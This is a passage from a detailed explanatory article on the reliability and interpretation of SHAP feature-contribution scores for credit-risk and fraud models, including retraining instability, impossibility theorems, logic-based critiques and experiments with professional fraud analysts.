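| 400 | 0.009 | 0.007 | Close to zero |

The results for trees on the larger credit dataset probably reflect this remaining noise. The dataset has ten features, and the researchers' settings allowed the software to try all 1,024 combinations, so the choice of background rows was the main remaining source of variation. TreeSHAP scores computed with the same rows should therefore vary about as much.

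Fixing the random seed makes the software use the same rows every time, so the chart repeats exactly, but so does its sampling error. Replacing the background with a small set of typical cases has a similar drawback. Hwang and colleagues did this with K-means, which groups similar cases and uses one representative for each group, and the scores hardly changed between runs. For the decision tree on the larger credit dataset, however, the top three features differed from those based on all the training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when the background was 100 random rows.

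Using more rows is a better remedy. For one neural network, the top three features changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 random rows and in 19% with 1,600. The faster tree algorithms can use the entire loan book, which eliminates this sampling noise.

### A procedure for checking the scores

A developer can test for both kinds of change on the cases that reviewers will actually see:

1. Choose a few hundred real cases, including some near the cut-off, and keep them and the background rows fixed.
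2. Retrain the model at least 25 times with different seeds, and keep only the versions that predict about as well as the deployed model on data held back from training.
3. Compute the scores for every case with every version, and record the top three features as well as the sizes of the scores.
4. Return to the deployed model and compute its scores again with several different samples of background rows.
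5. Report the range of each score, and show features as tied if their order often reverses.

Retraining produces less instability when the cases stay fixed. On the Breast Cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found 162 unstable pairs of features out of 435 when each retraining also used a new split into training and test data, and 102 when the data stayed the same.

Changing the random seed changes the model only if training uses random samples of rows or features. Without such sampling, XGBoost produced 50 identical models in their tests, which a developer could mistake for perfect stability. The alternative is to train each version on a different random 80% of the past cases. This also tests whether another sample of borrowers would have changed the scores, which is a slightly different question.

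For the applicant with high debt and low income, the report might look like this, with ranges invented for illustration:

| Feature | Deployed model | Range over 25 versions | Versions with the feature in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | +0.17 | +0.15 to +0.19 | 25 |
| Salary | +0.12 | 0 to +0.14 | 13 |
| Monthly pay | 0 | 0 to +0.13 | 12 |
| Salary and monthly pay together | +0.12 | +0.10 to +0.14 | – |

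Debt is clearly the largest contributor. The two income columns should share one bar, because their total is steady and only the division between them changes. Hwang and colleagues propose a similar report for repeated runs, with the median score, the range of scores and ranks, and how often each feature reached the top three. In their example, a neural network gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, but no feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. When the top three features vary this much, a reviewer should not see a list that presents three reasons as certain.

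How often two features must swap order before they count as tied is a judgement. The survey's 10% threshold is a reasonable start, but with 25 versions the result depends on whether two or three of them disagree, so borderline cases need more versions.

### Does an average still explain the deployed model?

Averaging the scores over the retrained versions would give a steadier chart. It would show about +0.06 each for salary and monthly pay, instead of +0.12 for one and 0 for the other. But if the deployed model uses only salary, a reviewer who suspected a typing error in the salary field would underestimate how much that field affected the prediction. The total could also be wrong. If the deployed model predicts a risk of 0.60 and the retrained versions predict 0.55 on average, the averaged bars add up to 0.55.

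*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that Shapley values add up across whole models just as they do across trees. Averaging the scores of 25 models therefore gives exactly the scores of a single model that averages their 25 outputs. If the lender doesn't use that model, the chart explains a model that played no part in the decision.

Caraker and colleagues accept much of this objection. They present DASH as an audit that runs beside the deployed model, and they recommend using the deployed model's own scores, with a warning about instability, to find faults in that model. They also suggest giving regulators the averaged ranking as a defensible explanation. That makes sense for a general statement about which features matter, but for a particular refusal it is better to give the deployed model's scores with their range, because that model produced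 the estimate.

Averaging also needs enough models. To keep the chance of putting two features in the wrong order at about 5%, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the number of models must be at least

2.71 × σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the average gap between the two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. A gap of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05 requires 17 models. For the hardest pair in the Breast Cancer data, two measures of tumour-cell size, the formula gives about 120. Averages over 25 models still reversed that pair about 30% of the time. The researchers report no reversals with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so there was probably just one such average to examine.

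According to Caraker and colleagues, Paillard and colleagues (2025) give the opposite advice. Paillard and colleagues recommend computing the scores from one large ensemble instead of combining explanations from several models, arguing that a single ensemble gives a consistent explanation. Caraker and colleagues reply that using one doesn't remove the instability. In their simulated data, a boosted model with 2,000 trees had a stability of 0.956, about the same as the best of 30 ordinary models.

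The two positions are compatible if the large ensemble consists of independently trained models and the lender uses their average prediction. Explaining the ensemble is then the same calculation as averaging its members' explanations, so the chart describes the model that made the prediction. Using an average need not reduce accuracy. On the simulated data, the prediction error was 0.576 for the models with different seeds and 0.613 for the best single model. A random forest is already an average of independently trained trees. Its stability on the Breast Cancer data was 0.922, but its error on the simulated data was much higher, at 0.957. A lender that deploys an average of boosted models has to run all of them for every application and has more models to test and maintain.

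## Deciding what may be concluded from a score

Even a stable, correctly computed score supports fewer conclusions than most readers want to draw from it. For the applicant with high debt and low income, Tree A's interventional scores are +0.17 for debt and +0.12 for income. These scores show that the model's prediction for this applicant is 0.29 above its average for the 100 borrowers, and that Shapley's formula attributes 0.17 of that gap to debt. A nonzero interventional score also shows that the model uses the feature for at least some people, because a feature the model ignores always scores zero.

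*Null importance* (2026) points out that a Shapley value of zero does not imply a contribution of zero. The score is an average, and its positive and negative terms can cancel. A model's owner can also manipulate the scores to hide the model's use of a sensitive feature, so a low score for such a feature doesn't show that the model ignores it.

### Scores and the effects of changes

Tree A's prediction would fall by 0.50 if the applicant's debt were lower, although a loan officer who sees +0.17 beside debt may expect the risk to fall by only 0.17. The table compares the interventional scores for each kind of borrower with the change in the prediction when one feature switches to its other value.

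| Borrower | Predicted risk | Debt's score | Income's score | Effect of switching debt | Effect of switching income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, low income | 0.60 | +0.17 | +0.12 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| High debt, high income | 0.20 | +0.07 | −0.18 | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| Low debt, low income | 0.10 | −0.23 | +0.02 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Low debt, high income | 0.10 | −0.13 | −0.08 | +0.10 | 0 |

The effect of 0.50 comes from comparing the first applicant with someone who has low debt and the same low income, and only ten of the 100 background borrowers fit that description. Debt's score is lower because it averages over all 100. Fifty of them also have high debt, so they add nothing to the score. The other 40 differ from the applicant in both debt and income, so part of the difference in prediction is attributed to income.

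The scores also have to add up to the gap of 0.29, so they can't equal the separate effects of changing debt and income. Lowering debt cuts the risk by 0.50 and raising income cuts it by 0.40, for a total of 0.90. Doing both cuts the risk by only 0.50, because income makes no difference once debt is low.

The third row shows how a score could lead to bad advice. Low income has a score of +0.02 for this borrower, yet Tree A would predict the same risk if the borrower earned more. In the second row, income has the longest bar, but if the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.15, only a change in debt would get this applicant approved.

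### Asking the model directly

Someone who wants to know how changing a feature would affect a prediction can edit its value and run the model again. This works better than a contribution score for telling an applicant what would reverse a refusal, checking whether a suspected typing error matters, or finding out how close a case is to the cut-off. For a model with 30 features, trying 20 values of each takes 600 predictions. Trying every combination of those values for each pair of features takes 174,000, which is still feasible for a few important cases.

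If either of two facts is enough to keep the predicted risk high, changing one feature at a time makes it seem that neither matters. The early methods that hid one feature at a time had the same weakness. Features that change together in real life, such as a debt and its monthly repayment, should also change together in the query. Otherwise, the model may be scoring a combination that never occurs.

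The scores are still useful to a reviewer who wants to know why a case stands out from the average or which facts to look at first. If the question is about the effect of a change, querying the model answers it more directly.

### Why a score can't show the direction of an effect

A more cautious reader might ignore the size of a score and rely only on its sign. For example, they might take a negative score for payment size to mean that the model rates larger payments as safer. Suppose two fraud models use only payment size, which has four equally common values.

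| Payment size | Risk in Model P | Risk in Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For a medium payment, both models predict a risk of 0.20, against a baseline of 0.30, so payment size scores −0.10 in both. If the payment were large instead, the predicted risk would rise by 0.20 in Model P and fall by 0.05 in Model Q. A fraud analyst looking at the chart for the medium payment could not tell which model had produced it.

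Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, and linear, meaning that when a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties. (In a survey of related work, Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, which is a mistake.)

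The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the background data include values outside that neighbourhood. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces further away, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. Under these assumptions, for any score and any behaviour near the case, some model in the family has both, because a model can offset what it does near the case with what it does far away, as Model Q does with its high risk for small payments.

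Here, "no better than random guessing" refers to a reader who sees only the scores and must choose between two descriptions of the model, such as "the risk rises with this feature" and "the risk falls". Bilodeau and colleagues look at how often the reader is right when each description is true, taking the worst model in each case. The two rates can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin (0.5 and 0.5) and always answering "rises" (1 and 0) both reach that limit, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee a higher total.

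A worst-case result does not show how often readers would go wrong with ordinary models. For a simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features of 20 test cases by up to a tenth of the feature's range. SHAP's accuracy was close to that of guessing, both for whether raising a feature would increase the output and for whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the case could do better on simple tabular data, but not on images.

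These experiments didn't include tree ensembles, and the theorem's assumptions don't strictly fit them, because a tree's output changes in steps rather than along straight lines. But Models P and Q are both small trees, so trees have the same ambiguity. A tree's slope doesn't help either, since a step function is flat almost everywhere. Running the model again with a larger payment distinguishes P from Q, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries of this kind.

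The scores still divide the gap correctly under the theorem. The theorem does not apply when the model is known to be linear, or when the developer has forced the predicted risk to rise with debt, although in the second case the direction is known from the constraint, not the score. But it does undermine some published conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. To test this, the researchers would have had to remove each criterion and recompute the benefit.

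### When the deciding feature scores zero

A different criticism comes from research that explains predictions with formal logic. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. A feature is relevant in this sense if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and irrelevant otherwise.

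*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with only two features. The version below uses loan features and outputs rescaled to look like risks. The four kinds of customer are equally common.

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customer | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| New customer | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Take a new customer with high debt. The model gives every new customer a risk of 0.40, so customer status guarantees the prediction and debt is irrelevant. The baseline is 0.35. The expected output is 0.40 when only status is known and 0.45 when only debt is known. The Shapley values are

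status: half of (0.40 − 0.35) + (0.40 − 0.45) = 0

debt: half of (0.45 − 0.35) + (0.40 − 0.40) = +0.05.

Debt gets all the credit for the prediction even though it couldn't have changed it, while status, which settled the prediction, scores zero. Status scores zero because being new raises the expected risk when debt is unknown and lowers it by the same amount when debt is known to be high. Choosing another version of Shapley values wouldn't help, since the two features are independent and the interventional, conditional and path-dependent values are all the same. Comparing the applicant with a single existing customer who has low debt would give debt +0.20 and status +0.10, which is still the wrong order if the feature that settled the prediction should score highest.

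Marques-Silva and Huang checked how common such cases are among all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs. Across all the functions, this happened for about 10% of input combinations, and an irrelevant feature had the highest score for only 0.16%.

An irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one even in trees that were not specially designed to show the problem. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined two decision trees from earlier publications. They found this error for 151 of 768 possible patients (19.7%) in a tree that classifies people by symptoms, and for 82 of 486 possible fruits (16.8%) in a tree that judges ripeness. These counts weight every combination of values equally, including some that may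 never occur, so the rate among real patients could be higher or lower.

### What the counterexamples refute

One could object that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, so they need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that they can't see what the scores could mean that wouldn't mislead people when the two disagree. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

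*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) traces the failed guarantee to the value function. In the example above, debt can't change the prediction for a customer known to be new, but it changes the expected output when the customer's status is unknown, so Shapley's zero-score rule doesn't apply to debt.

One patient in the symptom tree illustrates what the scores could mean. The absence of petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, was irrelevant to this patient's classification but scored −0.14, while the absence of vomiting was relevant and scored only +0.04. In some other patients, petechiae alone guaranteed the same classification, so their absence counted against it here, but the patient's age and lack of vomiting were enough to determine it. A doctor might reasonably want to know about such outweighed evidence, but would be wrong to think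 that the classification depended on it.

The published version of *Explainability is Not a Game* gives another example, a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. An honours student in the sciences gets a prediction of 1 because the model predicts 1 for every honours student. When the predictions for non-honours arts students change from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, honours status goes from the lowest-ranked feature, with a score of zero, to the highest-ranked. The article calls the reason for this shift inscrutable, but much of it comes from the baseline, which is the average prediction. That average falls from 1.42 to 0.92, so the student's prediction of 1 goes from below average to above average. The scores divide the difference between the student's prediction and the average among the features, so they can change when only other students' predictions change.

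The counterexamples refute a common reading of the chart, that the feature with the longest bar decided the case. They don't show an error in how the scores divide the gap. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that one counterexample is enough to disprove a theory. That is fair if the theory is that scores measure influence in the everyday sense, as some supporters of the scores have said.

### Scores based on guarantees

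The critics later proposed a fix that keeps Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the value function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces that function with one that equals 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the new customer with high debt, status alone guarantees the result, so status scores 1 and debt scores 0. With this change, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

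These scores can also take the lender's cut-off into account, if "the prediction" means the decision to approve or refuse. Take Tree A's applicant with high debt and low income again:

| Lender refuses anyone above | What guarantees the refusal | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | High debt alone | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | High debt and low income together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The new scores explain a refusal better than scores that ignore the cut-off. But they are never negative, so they can't show that a good income counted in someone's favour. They also aren't in units of risk, and an applicant just above the cut-off can get the same scores as one far above it. To explain the risk itself rather than the decision, someone has to choose how large a change in the output counts as a different prediction.

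A guarantee is also strict, because a single exception among thousands of possible combinations changes the value from 1 to 0, even if no real applicant has that combination. Létoffé and colleagues report that no fast algorithm is known for computing the repaired scores exactly. Their software, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling, and for complex models it checks the guarantee only against a sample of the model's outputs.

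### How often methods disagree

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP with those from SHAP's general-purpose software, using 50 test cases from each of ten tabular datasets. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. On three datasets with boosted trees, agreement averaged between 0.05 and 0.43, depending on the dataset and on whether the SHAP ranking considered the scores' signs. On two datasets with single decision trees, it averaged between 0.69 and 0.84.

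They conclude that the two methods are essentially uncorrelated. That fairly describes some of the boosted models but not the single trees. The highest score is also somewhat weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because it comes from a dataset with only four features, where two random rankings would score about 0.4. The comparison used SHAP's general-purpose software rather than TreeSHAP, so sampling noise may also have lowered the agreement.

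Low agreement doesn't mean that either method is wrong, because the two may be comparing the prediction with different cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If the prediction is compared with a case where both features are 0, each scores 0.5. If it is compared with a case where only the second is 0, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1.

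Methods that measure nearly the same quantity tend to agree, as path contributions and Shapley values did for random forests. If two charts for the same case disagree, a developer should first check whether they explain the same output, use the same background data and define an unknown feature in the same way. If all of these match, the likely causes are sampling noise and software faults. If any differ, the charts measure different quantities, and averaging them would produce numbers that measure neither.

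### From the model to the world

Readers often go further and treat the scores as facts about borrowers, customers or patients. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, searched the business literature from 2018 to 2024 and found 150 papers that used SHAP or LIME, another popular scoring method, to explain a model. In 42% of them, researchers used the scores to draw conclusions about the data. Some claimed to have found which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests. Of the 150 papers, 109 had appeared in leading journals, so research training is evidently not enough to prevent this misreading.

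Ragodos and colleagues tested such conclusions by simulating data with known linear effects. Even in this simple setting, the scores typically did not match the true effects, often not even in direction, and the match got worse as the number of features grew. The match was poor even when the model predicted well and the features were independent.

A linear model shows why. Suppose default risk rises by 0.02 for every extra 1,000 of debt, and the average debt is 10,000. A borrower who owes 6,000 gets a score for debt of

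0.02 × (6 − 10) = −0.08.

The score is negative because this borrower owes less than average. Someone who reads it as the effect of debt would conclude that debt protects people from default, when in fact debt makes default more likely. Dividing the score by the difference between the borrower's debt and the average recovers the effect: −0.08 / −4 = 0.02. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helped, as did averaging the explanations of several accurate models, but neither removed the problem. The division is impossible for a borrower with exactly average debt, whose score is zero. If the effect of debt is curved or depends on other features, there is no single effect to recover.

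Going from a score to a cause takes three inferences, each of which can fail. The first is how the model responds to the feature, which the reader can learn by querying the model directly but not from the score alone. The second is that the model's response matches the pattern in the data. It may not if the model is inaccurate or has divided an effect arbitrarily between correlated features. The third is that the pattern reflects a cause. The 100 loans would look the same whether debt caused the defaults or illness caused both the debt and the defaults.

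Ragodos and colleagues recommend using the scores to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. If a lender notices that recent changes of address score highly in many predictions, it can check whether movers default more often than similar borrowers who did not move. To find out whether a repayment holiday after a move would prevent defaults, it could offer one to a random half of the borrowers who move and compare the two groups.

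## Testing the scores with professional reviewers: three fraud-detection experiments

How well reviewers understand contribution scores does not by itself determine whether the scores improve their decisions. Only experiments with people can show whether they do. Three experiments on reviewing risky cases, published in 2021, 2024 and 2026, included professional fraud analysts. Researchers from Feedzai, a company that develops fraud-detection software, worked on all three, and the same three analysts took part in the first two, so the results are not independent.

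### Separating the scores from the prediction

Reviewers who see contribution scores normally see the prediction too. If they do better than reviewers who see only the facts of the case, the prediction may account for the whole improvement. A test therefore needs a control in which reviewers see the prediction without the scores. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly defines the value of an explanation as the average difference in people's accuracy with and without it.

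Well-known studies have left this control out. A 2018 trial with five anaesthetists, for example, compared doctors who had both predictions and SHAP scores with doctors who had neither, as Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024). The trial supported the system as a whole, but without a group that saw only predictions, it could not show what the scores added.

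Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, included the control. Their three analysts reviewed past card payments to an online retailer, which used a random forest to give each payment a risk score. The retailer's system approved or declined most payments automatically and sent only those with inconclusive risk scores to human reviewers. The analysts first worked with the transaction data alone, then with the risk score added, and finally with contribution scores too. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contribution scores in plain language, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

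The researchers compared TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter (path contributions) and LIME. They drew background data for LIME but ran TreeSHAP with its default settings, so TreeSHAP probably returned path-dependent scores. Half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent.

| What the analysts saw | Cases | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
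| Transaction data only | 200 | 62.0% | 36% | 16% | 59.5 s |
| Data and risk score | 200 | 51.0% | 25% | 20% | 44.6 s |
| Data, risk score and TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31% | 12% | 45.7 s |
| Data, risk score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 26% | 13% | 43.0 s |
| Data, risk score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27% | 10% | 50.3 s |

With the risk score, the analysts worked faster, but their accuracy fell to barely above chance. Adding TreeSHAP explanations raised accuracy by 8.7 points, recovering most of the loss, but this gain was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the 2021 study had credited the explanations with a significant increase in accuracy, but the study reported no such result for this comparison.

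The study could easily have missed a real gain of this size, because Jesus and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of 15 points. A simple calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range for TreeSHAP's gain of about 0 to 18 points, before any correction for testing several methods. The result is therefore inconclusive, but it is weak evidence that the scores help rather than evidence that they don't.

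All the analysts also completed the stages in the same order, so practice, tiredness or a change of habits could explain part of any difference between stages. The researchers randomly assigned payments to the stages, but this doesn't remove the problem.

### Three of the six features in common

The explanations depended heavily on the method. Each explanation showed analysts only the top six features for a payment, and on average TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of these, or about three. LIME shared 41% with TreeSHAP and 23.5% with TreeInterpreter. Two methods can agree closely across all 111 features and still pick different top sixes if many features have nearly equal scores, so these results don't necessarily conflict with Loecher's finding that path contributions and Shapley values are extremely similar for random forests.

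LIME's explanations were also the most repetitive. Together they used only 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in almost 90% of the explanations. TreeSHAP used 89 features and TreeInterpreter used 107. The analysts rated LIME as less helpful than the other two for deciding quickly, which fits its slower times, but the three methods didn't differ significantly in accuracy.

Jesus and colleagues also measured how much the analysts agreed with each other, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.41 with data only, −0.02 with the risk score, 0.15 with TreeSHAP and 0.53 with LIME. A few decisions could have produced these differences, because only about a dozen payments at each stage were reviewed by all three analysts.

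### What the fraud rate does to accuracy

In the retailer's real review queue, about 15% of payments were fraudulent, not 50%. The fraud rate alone can change which arm of an experiment (a group of cases reviewed under the same conditions) looks best. Suppose the analysts of 2021 had caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of legitimate payments, but with the real fraud rate:

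| What the analysts saw | Accuracy at about 50% fraud | Accuracy at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62% | 77% |
| Data and risk score | 51% | 72% |
| Data, risk score and TreeSHAP | 60% | 79% |

The analysts now do better with TreeSHAP than with the data alone, although none of their decisions has changed. With TreeSHAP, they declined fewer legitimate payments but missed more frauds, and this trade-off looks better when most payments are legitimate.

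An artificial fraud rate can also change analysts' decisions. Analysts who are used to seeing mostly legitimate payments may approve too many when half are fraudulent. The analysts given only the risk score and the data approved about 77% of payments, so their accuracy could not have exceeded 73%, even if every payment they declined was fraudulent.

### Counting errors in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the real fraud rate and 500 payments per arm. The retailer loses more by missing a fraud than by declining a legitimate payment of the same size, so they replaced accuracy as the main measure with the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned.

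They assumed that a customer's future purchases would be worth three times the current one, so approving a legitimate payment of $100 brings in $400. A missed fraud costs three times its amount, or $300, which includes fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Wrongly declining a payment loses the sale half the time and the customer one time in ten, for an expected cost of

0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80.

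Take 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in 85 × $400 = $34,000. Three invented reviewers show how far accuracy and losses can diverge:

| Reviewer | Frauds missed | Legitimate payments declined | Accuracy | Share of revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 15 | 0 | 85% | 13.2% |
| Lenient | 8 | 10 | 82% | 9.4% |
| Strict | 3 | 15 | 82% | 6.2% |

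The reviewer who approves everything is the most accurate but also loses the most money. The other two are equally accurate, but the lenient reviewer loses 50% more money than the strict one.

Costs like these are partly guesswork. The researchers took them from past transactions and conversations with the analysts, then repeated the comparison with a range of other values. No combination produced a significant difference between the arms. The analysts also said that their managers often change the balance between speed and caution in live work, for example during busy shopping periods, so no single set of costs would suit the whole year.

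### Results at the real fraud rate

Analysts could now also escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they do in their normal work. The researchers counted every escalated payment as correctly decided but added ten minutes to its review time. The last column of the table excludes the added minutes to show roughly how long the analysts themselves took.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Reported time | Time without the added minutes |
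|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 44 s |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 49 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49 s |
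| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 53 s |

The risk score raised accuracy by almost six points, after lowering it by eleven in 2021. The different fraud rate can't fully explain this reversal, because the score still performs worst when the 2021 results are adjusted to 15% fraud. Other design changes, the analysts' growing experience and chance could all have contributed. The risk score didn't significantly reduce losses, because the analysts caught no more fraud with it and the extra accuracy came from declining fewer legitimate payments.

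None of the three explanation methods significantly changed losses, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the risk score alone. TreeSHAP significantly increased the reported time, by 16 seconds. About six of those seconds come from a statistically non-significant increase in escalations, each counted as ten minutes. The analysts' own reviewing took about ten seconds longer, a slowdown of about a quarter.

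The uncertainty about losses is larger than the table suggests. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives 90% intervals for the share of revenue lost of 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP and 6.8% to 11.2% with the risk score alone. Combining the two gives a rough range for TreeSHAP's effect, from 2.4 percentage points less revenue lost to 3.4 points more. At the favorable end, TreeSHAP would cut losses by about a quarter, so although the experiment found no benefit, it was too small to rule out a useful one.

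### Random and irrelevant features as placebos

A list of reasons might make people slow down and think, whatever it contains. To test this, Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebo arms. One showed randomly chosen features from the data. The other showed facts that the analysts could verify but that were unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds on the timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4, each with a randomly chosen direction.

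Losses with the random features were 9.0%, almost the same as with the risk score alone and slightly lower than with any of the real methods. The irrelevant features slowed the analysts about as much as the real explanations did, and so did the random features when the minutes added for escalations are excluded. The slowdown therefore probably comes from having more to read on the screen.

The placebos may have done harm. Analysts caught 30% of frauds with irrelevant features, compared with 49% with the risk score alone. Each arm contained only about 70 frauds, but a simple test on the published percentages suggests that chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the results of these arms as similar, which is true of the losses but hard to accept for the frauds caught. This is one of many possible comparisons, so the difference needs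 confirmation.

The order of the arms also makes the placebo comparison less certain, because TreeSHAP came first among the explanation arms and the placebos came last. The researchers suggest that by then the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. The analysts also approved more payments in the placebo arms, about 86% compared with 83% for TreeSHAP, and this alone could lower the number of frauds caught.

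### More confidence, same decisions

After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence from 1 to 5. According to the longer 2022 preprint of the study, they gave the top rating to 12% of decisions with data only, 24% with the risk score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Compared with the risk score alone, only the increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. TreeSHAP did significantly improve the analysts' opinion of the information they had, which they rated 4 or 5 in 64% of cases, up from 54%.

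Analysts reported the most confidence with LIME and also had the highest losses with it, though these were not significantly higher than in the other arms. A company that chose its explanation method by asking analysts how confident they felt would have picked LIME. If the analysts had really been more certain, they should have escalated fewer payments, but the escalation rate did not fall with any of the real methods.

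With the random or irrelevant placebo features, the analysts' confidence returned to about the level for the risk score alone, and they rated the information as worse than when they had only the transaction data. Only plausible features raised their confidence, but losses were much the same whether the features were plausible or not.

Other research has found that people can respond to an explanation with no useful content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews studies in which placebo explanations raised trust or made people agree more with an AI classifier, although in one study trust rose only when people thought the explanation came from a human. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found that written explanations of SHAP scores made language-model judges more confident because text was present, not because of what it said. This result may not apply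 to people. The professional analysts in the fraud study could at least tell sensible features from nonsensical ones.

A stricter test would use a placebo that is harder to recognise. A developer could show analysts the features that usually rank highest, with their values for the payment under review but contribution scores from another payment. If analysts did as well with these as with the correct scores, the case-specific scores would be adding nothing.

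### What three analysts can show

The three analysts were the only ones available for this work. A statistical model that allowed for differences between them confirmed the slowdown, but it can't show how other analysts would respond. In the interviews afterwards, one analyst reported checking the explanations carefully against the data, while another stopped using any that didn't make sense and worked faster as a result. With only three people, the average depends heavily on which strategies they happen to use. The analysts may also have checked more than they normally would, because the experiment gave them fewer payments to review than a normal shift and more time for each.

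Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, draw a much broader conclusion from this study and one other, that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". The fraud study doesn't support that for explanations in general. It tested six-feature lists with three people, on payments that were hard for the model to classify. The other study was about assigning papers to suitable reviewers, but its participants did a simplified task, matching a summary to the right article from several candidates. Most felt helped by highlights from popular explanation methods, but the highlights led to significantly worse decisions than the prediction alone. This is stronger evidence of harm, although the study used substitutes for both the real task and the people who do it.

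Highlights designed for the matching task did improve decisions. They marked similar passages in the two texts being compared, which gave participants information about the match itself instead of about the model.

### Did the scores contain anything useful?

A contribution score is computed from the transaction and the model, so it adds no information about the customer beyond what is already in the data. It can help an analyst only by drawing attention to the right facts or by revealing a weakness in the prediction. Martin and colleagues looked for useful information in the scores by replacing the analysts with random forests. They trained the forests on 1,000 payments to detect fraud from the transaction, the risk score and the explanation, and tested them on 500.

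The stand-ins lost 8.1% of revenue with TreeSHAP, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% without an explanation. The intervals overlapped widely, so the explanations added no detectable information. This agrees with the result for the analysts. But a random forest doesn't get tired or overlook a field on a crowded screen, so if the scores mainly help by saving reviewers' attention, an experiment with stand-ins can't detect that benefit.

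Martin and colleagues then gave the stand-ins only the risk score and the explanation, without the full transaction. With TreeSHAP, losses rose from 8.1% to 9.7%, but the increase was not significant. Six well-chosen features may therefore contain most of the useful information in a transaction's 112. A shorter screen could save time, though nobody had tested one with analysts. The analysts had suggested something similar, using the explanations to rearrange the interface. But they also said that many features matter about equally when a payment is legitimate, so a short screen might make it harder to clear an honest customer.

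### Eight kinds of Shapley value

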